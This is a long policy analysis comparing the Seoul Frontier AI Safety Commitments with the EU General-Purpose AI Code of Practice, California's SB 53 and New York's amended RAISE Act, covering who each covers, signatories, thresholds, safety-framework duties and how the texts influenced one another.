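# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments as a Template for Law: The EU Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

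## The Seoul commitments and the three sets of rules that followed

On 21 May 2024, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea, joint hosts of an international AI summit in Seoul, announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), which had no legal force. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document stating how it assesses and manages severe risks from its most advanced models, and to set limits on the risk it would accept.

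Three sets of rules backed by law now cover much of what the Seoul commitments cover. The European Union has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The code has three chapters, and "the Code" below means only the one on safety and security. California has the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53. New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which the state rewrote before it took effect. "The amended RAISE Act" below means the rewritten version.

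| | Date | Legal force | Start | Supervising body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul commitments | Announcement 21 May 2024 | Voluntary pledge | Safety frameworks due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | None |
| The Code | Publication 10 July 2025 | Voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | AI Office of the European Commission |
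| SB 53 | Signature 29 September 2025 | Statute | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services (receives reports) |
| Amended RAISE Act | First signature 19 December 2025, amendment 27 March 2026 | Statute | 1 January 2027 | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General brings penalty cases |

### The Seoul text

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the commitments in full in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They consist of eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three outcomes.

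Outcome 1, on managing risk:

- I: Assess a model's risks across its lifecycle, before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- II: Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and watch how close a model comes to them.
- III: Explain how mitigations will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model).
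- IV: Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model at all.
- V: Keep investing in the ability to do all of this.

Outcome 2, on accountability:

- VI: Adhere to paragraphs I to V, with internal governance, assigned roles and sufficient resources.

Outcome 3, on transparency:

- VII: Tell the public how the company is implementing the commitments, and give trusted actors such as home governments the details that are too sensitive to publish.
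- VIII: Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the safety framework and the company's adherence to it.

Paragraph IV ends with the halt commitment, the one promise in the text that could force a company to give up a product. It applies only if mitigations cannot keep the risk below thresholds the company itself has chosen.

The same goes for most of the structure. The company picks the thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them, and judges whether its own mitigations have worked. The text limits these choices a little. A company has to explain how it arrived at its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should also take input from trusted actors, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But the phrase "as appropriate" appears four times, and a company could satisfy paragraph VIII by stating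 that it involves no outsiders. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, and even loosen it, so long as they publish the change and their reasons.

The document opens with a list of existing good practices that the companies "affirm", including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or cause harm), protection against insider threats, rewards for outsiders who find vulnerabilities, and ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images. The list contains no numbers or thresholds, and the main commitments are in the eight paragraphs.

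The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition sets no numerical threshold, and the bar rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that qualified in May 2024 may not qualify now. Read literally, the eight paragraphs do not cover any models from a signatory whose models trail the best ones. No one is responsible for deciding such cases.

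Nobody has the job of enforcing the commitments either. The text mentions home governments as bodies to consult and inform, and it sets no consequence for breaking a commitment. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), the British technology ministry answered the publication's question about mandatory commitments by saying that the agreements "speak for themselves". Four developers had agreed at the earlier Bletchley summit to open their systems for testing before release, but Politico had reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet provided access.

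Nine of the original sixteen signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* gives the home countries of the rest as Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral AI), South Korea (Naver and Samsung Electronics), the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute) and China (Zhipu.ai). On 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, an update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added more signatories. According to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, they were the chip maker Nvidia, the American coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai, which brought the total to twenty.

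### In what sense the Code is binding

The Code itself does not bind anyone. The duties behind it do.

Those duties are in Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. They apply to any company that provides a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which draws on the Commission's guidance, companies must evaluate the model and run adversarial tests on it, assess and reduce its risks, document and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties also apply to models released under an open licence.

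Article 55 is brief about all this, and the Code supplies the detail in ten commitments, divided into numbered measures. Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, and the process overran its original deadline of May 2025, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Article 55 and of Article 53, which sets lighter duties for all general-purpose models. The Code is still non-binding, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) noted.

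A company that signs the code gains an easier way to prove that it obeys the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether a signatory adheres to the code. A signatory can withdraw at any time. A company can also sign only some chapters, but it then loses the benefit for the others. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

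A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. It must report its measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and explain why they are enough. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the Code, which makes the Code a benchmark even for companies that don't sign it. The AI Office may also send these companies more requests for information and for access to their models.

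Signing the code of practice does not prove compliance either. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, reproduces the code's objectives in *AI Act Documents* on its website about the Act. The objectives include the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office could in principle accept that a company had followed every measure and still find it in breach of Article 55. By the same logic, a company that departs from a measure has not necessarily broken the law if it can show by other adequate means that it meets the duty.

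The duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the EU market by then have a two-year grace period, so the same company can have one model under the full duties and an older one still in transition. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission began by sending requests for information to more than 30 companies in late August 2026, Arab48 reported, and by November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

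### Who has signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), lists 21 companies as signatories to all three chapters. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere. The others are Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

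xAI is the only partial signatory. It signed the safety and security chapter, and must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

The official page does not list refusals. The prominent refusal was Meta's, in the summer of 2025, as Bertuzzi reported. Meta did sign a different EU code in July 2026, on labelling AI-generated content. Reinisch (2026) announced this for the company in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*.

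The list has also shrunk. An earlier copy of the European Commission page had 28 full signatories. Eight of those companies, most of them little known (such as Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing), are no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta has been added. The Commission gives no reason on the page for the departures. None of the eight had signed the Seoul commitments.

Of the twenty Seoul signatories, eight have signed the whole EU Code of Practice and xAI has signed only its safety chapter. The other eleven have not signed: Meta, Nvidia, Inflection AI and Magic from the United States, and all seven signatories from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Thirteen of the Code's signatories never signed the Seoul commitments. Several of them may have no model to which the safety chapter applies, since the Commission lets a company sign without having one.

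### The two state laws

SB 53 is entirely mandatory. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires companies above a certain size to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The legislature found that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but it stepped in because not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. An existing agency, the Office of Emergency Services, receives reports under the law.

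New York took longer to arrive at a similar law. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers, which she signed the following March. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm alert, describes the result as closer to California's law, with the same key definitions and, in places, the same language. The two states differ on supervision. New York set up a new office, DIGIT, inside its Department of Financial Services, which can write regulations that add reporting or publication requirements. The comparable power of California's Office of Emergency Services is much narrower. That office can designate federal rules as equivalent to the state's own rules on incident reports.

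### Whom each one covers

The Seoul commitments cover only the frontier models of the companies that signed. Each of the later sets of rules needed a test that would cover companies whether or not they volunteered.

The EU's test starts from capability. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting describe the core of the legal definition of systemic risk as risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is very close to Seoul's wording. Because capability is hard to measure in advance, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A company can contest the presumption.

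The chairs drafted the Code assuming that 5 to 15 providers would fall under it, but they warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 compute threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, set up a quick way to contest it, or consider factors other than compute.

The state laws set the threshold ten times higher than the EU's, at 10^26 operations, and count fine-tuning and other later training along with the original run. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk under the EU rules but is not a frontier model under either state law. A company that has trained a frontier model, or in California has begun to, is a frontier developer. It must produce a transparency report for each new model and report serious safety incidents. Only a large frontier developer, with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar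 year, must have a safety framework. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large group can be a large frontier developer.

This makes the state laws narrower than the Seoul commitments for small companies. A start-up could train a model at the frontier without California requiring a safety framework from it, whereas the Seoul text expects one from any signatory, whatever its size.

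All three sets of rules can apply to foreign developers. The New York law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, and California's definition of a developer has no nationality test. The EU's rules depend on whether a company offers the model on the EU market. Chinese companies were among those that received the Commission's questions in August 2026.

The harder problem is that outsiders may be unable to tell who is covered. The transparency report under SB 53 covers release date, languages, intended uses and, for large developers, summaries of risk assessments, but not training compute. The legislature seems to have recognised this problem, since it requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether people other than the developer could verify them. An open letter that Uuk summarised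 in November 2026 similarly criticises the EU, whose most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

The rules apply differently to six of the Seoul signatories. "Open" marks a case that depends on the company's training compute or revenue, or on whether it offers a qualifying model in the EU.

| Company | Seoul commitments | Article 55 of the AI Act | The Code | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
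| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (US) | May 2024 | Applies | Signatory | Very likely a large frontier developer |
| Meta (US) | May 2024 | Open | Declined | Very likely a large frontier developer |
| Mistral AI (France) | May 2024 | Open | Signatory | Open |
| Cohere (Canada) | May 2024 | Open | Signatory | Open |
| Zhipu.ai (China) | May 2024 | Open | Not on the list | Open |
| Magic (US) | February 2025 | Open | Not on the list | Open |

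OpenAI is the clearest case, because the Code's chairs name its o3 model as an example of a model with systemic risk. OpenAI and Meta clearly meet the revenue test, and "very likely" reflects uncertainty only about the compute figure. Mistral and Cohere have signed the Code, but signing does not establish that Article 55 applies to them. The Commission expects a signatory without a systemic-risk model to specify which of its other models it will treat under the chapter. Meta refused to sign, but if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it still has the same duties as OpenAI and must prove compliance without relying on the Code.

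### Clause against clause

The next table pairs each Seoul paragraph with its nearest counterparts. Numbers in the SB 53 column refer to section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code unless the cell gives another section. The New York column lists duties by subject, following Wiley Rein.

Provisions in the same row deal with the same subject but can differ greatly in strength. On transparency, for example, the Code is weaker than the pledge in one respect. Companies give the AI Office their full safety framework, but they must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The provisions in the row for paragraph IV differ even more, since neither state law contains a duty to halt.

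| Seoul commitments | The Code | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening pledge: publish a safety framework | Measures 1.1 to 1.4, 10.2 | (a) | Large frontier developers publish a safety framework |
| I: assess risks across the lifecycle | Measures 1.2, 2.1 to 3.5 | (a)(2), (a)(5), (a)(10) | Framework covers risk assessment, third-party assessment and internal use |
| II: thresholds for intolerable risk | Measure 4.1 | (a)(2) | Framework covers thresholds for catastrophic risk |
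| III: mitigations, including security of weights | Measures 5.1, 6.1, 6.2 | (a)(3), (a)(7) | Framework covers mitigations and security of unreleased weights |
| IV: process at a threshold; halt in the extreme | Measure 4.2 | (a)(4), a review before deployment or extensive internal use; no duty to halt | Framework covers review of mitigations; no duty to halt |
| V: keep improving; follow standards and best practice | Measures 1.3, 3.5 | (a)(1), (a)(6), (b)(1) | Framework covers national standards; yearly update |
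| VI: adherence, governance, roles and resources | Measures 1.3, 8.1 to 8.3 | (a) "comply with", (a)(9) | Framework covers internal governance; penalties for breaking one's own framework |
| VII: public transparency; more detail for governments | Measures 1.4, 7.1 to 7.7, 10.1, 10.2 | (c), (d), (f) | Transparency reports; summaries of internal-use risk to DIGIT every three months |
| VIII: role of outside actors | Measures 1.1 point (2)(d), 7.2, 7.4 | (a)(5), (c)(2)(C) | Transparency reports state how far third-party evaluators took part |
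| No paragraph: incident reports to a public body | Measures 9.1 to 9.4 | (a)(8); section 22757.13(c), 15 days | 72 hours |
| No paragraph: ban on misleading statements about risk | None | (e) | Penalties for false or misleading statements |
| No paragraph: statement of ownership | None | None | Disclosure statement to DIGIT, renewed every two years |

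## How company safety frameworks became a legal requirement

The Seoul commitments are the obvious candidate for the template because they are the oldest of the four texts and overlap with the other three, but lawmakers could have taken the idea directly from companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first company safety framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. Lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento had also begun their own work before companies signed the commitments.

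The EU Code of Practice reuses some wording from the Seoul commitments, which its drafters named as one of their sources. California's legislature cited company practice and drew on a report that the governor had commissioned, so any influence from Seoul on SB 53 was probably indirect. New York took most of the RAISE Act's final wording from SB 53.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
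| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act |
| February 2024 | Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments; the Council of the EU approves the AI Act |
| September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| November 2024 | The AI Office publishes the first draft of the Code |
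| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act; the California report comes out |
| July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final Code |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| March 2026 | Governor Kathy Hochul signs the amendment to the RAISE Act |

### What existed before the summit

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework four days before the Seoul announcement. Both share a basic design with Anthropic's policy. In each, the company names capabilities that could cause severe harm, sets levels for them, tests its models against those levels and applies stronger safeguards at higher levels. Paragraphs II to IV of the Seoul text follow much the same order. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that the Seoul text's light touch reflects negotiation with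 the companies in the weeks before the summit.

Thresholds and mitigations in a later rule are weak evidence that it drew on the Seoul commitments, because a drafter could have found them in any of the company documents. Shared wording is better evidence, especially wording from the Seoul paragraphs on transparency and outside actors, which restate company policy less than the others do.

The AI Act itself cannot derive from the Seoul commitments. Negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, the European Parliament voted for the text in March 2024, and the Council gave the last political approval on the day the commitments were announced. Article 55 does not require companies to write a safety framework or set thresholds; those details came later, in the Code of Practice. The closest provision in the Act is recital 114, a non-binding explanatory paragraph that gives "risk-management policies"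 as an example of how a company might deal with systemic risk.

The computing threshold in the state laws came from Executive Order 14110, not from the Seoul text, which contains no such figure. The order required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but both state laws use the same figure. According to CSIS, the figure was also a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who were working on their own rules for frontier models at about the same time.

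California also had a safety framework bill three months before the summit. Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to write and follow a "safety and security protocol", but it went far beyond any company's policy. According to CSIS, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, along with some cheaper fine-tuned models, and it put duties on developers, auditors and operators of computing clusters. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, and the bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome.

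Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also bases its coverage on size.

### Seoul in the drafting of the Code

The drafters of the Code had a legal reason to consider the Seoul commitments, because Article 56 of the AI Act, which provides for codes of practice, requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account. The EU had also attended the summit and was a party to the Seoul Declaration, a separate statement by political leaders reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

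The experts started work in October 2024, and the AI Office published their first draft on 14 November, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists its sources in the conclusion, including existing best practices, nearly 430 submissions, a workshop with providers, international approaches and, "most importantly", the AI Act. The international approaches include the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the G7's code of conduct and the Bletchley Declaration. This is the clearest documented link between Seoul and any of the later rules, although the Commitments are one entry in a long list and the drafters did not say which measures came from which source.

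Paragraph VII of the Seoul text lets a company withhold information if publishing it would make a risk worse or would "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Measure 22 of the first draft of the EU Code of Practice uses the same twelve words in an exception to the same kind of duty. The drafters knew the Seoul text, and it is hard to believe that they arrived at this phrase independently.

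Companies objected that publishing a full report on each model was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. The experts kept the Seoul phrase in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) but clarified that a model card, a short public description of a model, could replace the report. The final Code drops the phrase and requires only summaries, and only where they are needed to assess or mitigate risk.

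Something similar happened to the thresholds. In the first draft, the experts asked companies to define at least one tier of severity at which the risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards", a close paraphrase of paragraph II of the Seoul text. In the second draft "intolerable" became "unacceptable", and the final Code refers to "systemic risk acceptance criteria". The idea stayed the same, but the Seoul text gave the drafters little else to work with, because it left companies to set the thresholds and most signatories had not yet published a framework. In the first draft, the experts also asked readers what the tiers should be and whether a standard was starting to form.

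The final Code also contains a close parallel to paragraph VIII, which uses the phrase "if at all". Measure 1.1, point (2)(d), of the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires a company's framework to describe "whether and, if so, by what process" input from external actors, including governments, influences its decision to proceed with a model. As with paragraph VIII, a company can comply by stating that outsiders have no role.

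The first draft of this measure was stricter. It required companies to set out when their decisions would have input from external actors or require their authorisation, and it named the AI Office as an example. The conditional wording came later and brought the Code closer to Seoul on this point. The experts may have gone back to the Seoul text, or they may have softened a demand that companies disliked and arrived at similar wording that way. The resemblance is strong, but there is no record of borrowing, and the two provisions cover different things, since paragraph VIII is about assessment and the Code's measure is about decisions to proceed.

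The Code's list of risks cannot have come from the Seoul commitments, whose eight paragraphs refer to "severe risks" without naming any. The final Code names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. In the second draft, the experts explained that they had looked for risks sufficiently recognised in major international documents, such as the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, the interim International Scientific Report on the safety of advanced AI, and work by the United Nations and the OECD.

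Company policies were themselves a source for the Code. Measure 4.6 of the Code's second draft required each signatory to keep its framework up to the state of the art, taking into account other companies' published frameworks. CSIS cites a 2025 comparison by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, which found a great deal of alignment between public company frameworks and the Code's safety measures. This alignment could come from borrowing in either direction, and some borrowing from the Code has already happened. For example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) primarily on the Code and only secondarily on its own survey of company policies.

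The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the scientific report published ahead of the Seoul summit and welcomed the pledge when the companies signed it. He told Tech Monitor (2024) that the voluntary commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Within months he was chairing the working group that wrote the EU Code's measures on technical mitigation.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

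When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a group of academics to advise on how to regulate frontier models. They delivered their advice on 17 June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report emphasized transparency and also supported third-party evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers.

When Wiener introduced SB 53 that January, the bill did not yet include its central duty to publish a safety framework. The Assembly added that duty later, along with requirements for transparency reports and the reporting of critical safety incidents, according to the Legislature's analysis of the amended bill (California Legislature, 2025). According to CSIS, the July 2025 Assembly version also required companies to retain a third-party evaluator, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

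Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as codifying elements of the report, and the legislature endorsed the working group's recommended principles in its findings. SB 53 also descends from SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same author that Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a stricter version of the new law. SB 53 kept the compute threshold and the idea of a written safety document, but dropped the duties on computing clusters and the power to shut models down.

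The companies' influence also appears in finding (l), where the legislature called published frameworks an existing industry best practice, though an uneven one. The legislature presented the framework duty as a way to make that practice uniform and enforceable, rather than as a way to implement an international pledge, and the statute does not mention Seoul.

Anthropic supported SB 53, according to a committee analysis by the California Assembly. The same analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors (Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) and several business and technology associations that opposed it or demanded amendments. In 2025 Anthropic also published a proposal for a transparency law, which it recommended to legislators at state, federal and international level. CSIS points out that this proposal has no security measures, whereas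 SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased model weights.

The Seoul commitments may still have contributed indirectly. Before the summit, only three of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first ones in February 2025, when the Seoul deadline arrived. California's legislators described frameworks as an industry best practice and relied on that description. By then the practice had spread well beyond the companies that invented it, and the pledge is a likely reason. The timing supports this, but it does not show what those companies would have done without the pledge, or whether the legislature would have acted on the example of three developers.

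Other parts of SB 53 did not come from the Seoul commitments. Current US frontier bills define catastrophic harm by thresholds for deaths and financial damage, which the Seoul text does not include. According to CSIS, earlier versions of the bills set the threshold at 100 deaths, the final text of SB 53 lowered it to 50, and other states followed. SB 53 was also the first of the state bills to list loss of control over a model as a risk.

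The California report and the Code share two authors, which explains some of their similarities better than any influence from Seoul does. Rishi Bommasani, the report's first-named author, was vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency. Anka Reuel, another author, was vice-chair of the governance group, which worked on the safety chapter. The report and the final Code came out less than a month apart.

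CSIS generalizes from overlaps like this one, arguing that the texts evolved together between late 2023 and 2025 as the same academics, civil society groups and handful of large developers moved from one process to the next. Bengio, for example, had vocally supported SB 1047 before he worked on the Code. This account fits the dates better than a single line of descent from Seoul. But shared participants show only that ideas could have passed between the processes, not which ideas did or in which direction, and the account would fit almost any pattern of similarity. For particular provisions, the drafts and the legislative record are still better evidence.

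### New York changes its model

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a larger model, with a cost threshold of $5 million. CSIS thinks legislators probably added this category because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released that January. The bill set its threshold for mass casualties at 100 deaths or serious injuries and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Early versions had also required audits and protected whistleblowers.

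California then enacted its law before New York did. Newsom's signing statement for SB 53 presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the RAISE Act the better model because it required reasonable safeguards and would provide recourse against companies that failed to protect the public.

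The March 2026 amendment replaced much of the legislature's text. New York dropped the cost tests and the category for distilled models, and adopted California's revenue test of $500 million. It also lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50 and added loss of control to the listed risks. This is the best documented case of borrowing between the sets of rules. Wiley Rein noted the overlap in wording, and California's law came before the amendment, so New York clearly borrowed from California.

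The amended RAISE Act keeps one part of the older design, the 72-hour limit for developers to report a safety incident, which was proposed in SB 1047 and in the act's first version. California settled on 15 days for most incidents. The RAISE Act's connection to the Seoul commitments therefore comes through California's law, and is no stronger than that law's own connection to them.

The same wording has since spread to bills in other states. Illinois approved its own frontier AI bill, S.B. 315, in 2026, and a Massachusetts bill uses the same revenue test as California's law. Both bills have the threshold of 50 deaths, according to CSIS.

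### The two host governments

Neither of the governments that announced the Seoul commitments has turned them into law.

In the United Kingdom, the Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to regulate the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models through binding rules. It won the election in July, six weeks after the summit, and repeated its intention to legislate in that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament. By autumn 2026 it had not introduced a frontier AI bill. None of the twenty signatories has its headquarters in the country, so a British law would have had to apply to foreign developers, as the EU's does.

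South Korea's National Assembly adopted the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Most of the act covers promotion of the AI industry, AI used in high-stakes areas such as health care, and labels for AI-generated content. Article 32 covers the most powerful systems. Companies that train a system with more computing power than a threshold set by government decree must identify, assess and reduce risks across the system's lifecycle, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

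These duties resemble Article 55 of the EU's AI Act more than the Seoul commitments. Companies do not have to publish a safety framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk or commit to halting development. Korean law therefore requires Naver and Samsung Electronics, the two Korean signatories, to manage the risks of any model large enough to qualify, but their promise to publish a safety framework is still voluntary.

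## The duty to write, publish and follow a safety framework

At Seoul, companies promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 and to explain publicly any later change in their approach. The eight paragraphs of the commitments list subjects the framework should cover, such as thresholds and mitigations, but companies could decide its length, how often to revisit it and, for most subjects, how much detail to give. The Code and the two state laws have rules for each stage, from writing a framework to revising it.

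| Stage | Seoul commitments | The Code | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contents | Subjects of paragraphs I to VIII | Measure 1.1, covering the whole chapter | Ten topics | Same ten topics, "in detail" |
| Adoption | By the Paris summit | Two weeks before release at the latest | No lead time before release | No lead time before release |
| Publication | Yes, with exceptions | Summary only, where necessary; full copy to the AI Office | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
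| Duty to follow it | Implied | Measure 1.2 | "comply with" | "comply with" |
| Regular review | No fixed interval | Every 12 months or sooner | Yearly | Yearly |
| Changes | Public reasons, no deadline | Changelog; copy to the AI Office within five business days | Publication with a justification within 30 days, if material | Same as California |

### What goes into a framework

According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a large frontier developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics:

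1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them
3. applying mitigations in response to those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
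6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures
7. securing unreleased model weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. internal governance
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

Most of these topics, though not incident response, have a counterpart in the Seoul commitments. Internal use is covered at most implicitly, by the promise to assess risks across a model's lifecycle.

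New York's list has the same ten topics in the same order as California's, but the introductory wording differs. In California the framework "describes how" the company "approaches" each topic, while in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* it "describes in detail how" the company "handles" them. A general statement of policy would fit California's wording better than New York's. DIGIT can also write regulations, which may settle how much detail New York requires.

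The Code is more prescriptive. Under Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a framework must give a high-level description of what the company does, and plans to do, to follow the whole chapter. It must also contain:

- the points in a model's life at which the company will run quick, lighter tests
- the company's criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including its systemic risk tiers (measurable levels of model capability)
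- the mitigations it would need at each tier
- forecasts of when its models will reach a higher tier
- whether, and how, input from outsiders affects its decisions to go ahead with a model
- who inside the company is responsible for managing each part of the risk
- how it will update the framework

The EU Code requires companies to make forecasts, which the Seoul commitments and the state laws do not. For each risk that has tiers, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can use forecasts made jointly with other companies, but it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The AI Office could use the forecast to ask whether the mitigations for the next tier will be ready before the model is.

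The Code also requires companies to justify their testing points and their criteria for acceptable risk. The state laws require a company to justify a material change to its framework, but not the choices in the original.

### Adoption and revision

Article 52(1) of the AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission when a model meets the test for systemic risk. The Code requires the company to confirm its framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. A company that notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans to release the model on 20 March has until 6 March to confirm its framework. If it instead plans to release in June, it has until 29 March.

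"Confirm" here means that the company itself approves the framework. The AI Office does not approve frameworks, but the company must give it unredacted access within five business days of confirming a framework or any update to it.

SB 53's section on frameworks has no such lead time, so a company needs a published framework as soon as it counts as a large frontier developer. A frontier developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2026 would come under the duty on 1 January 2027.

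The rules on review differ more. Under the Code, a company must assess its framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework no longer works or is no longer being followed. Such grounds include a material change in how the company develops models, and a serious incident or near miss, even one involving another company's similar model.

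In the assessment, the company first asks whether the framework is adequate for its models as they are now and as it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. It must then record every instance since the last assessment in which it did not follow the framework, along with the reasons, and write a plan to fix the problem if it could happen again.

This amounts to a yearly self-audit, but the AI Office may not see it. Measure 1.4, on notifications, covers the framework and its updates but does not mention the assessments, so the AI Office would probably have to request them to see the lapses a company has recorded.

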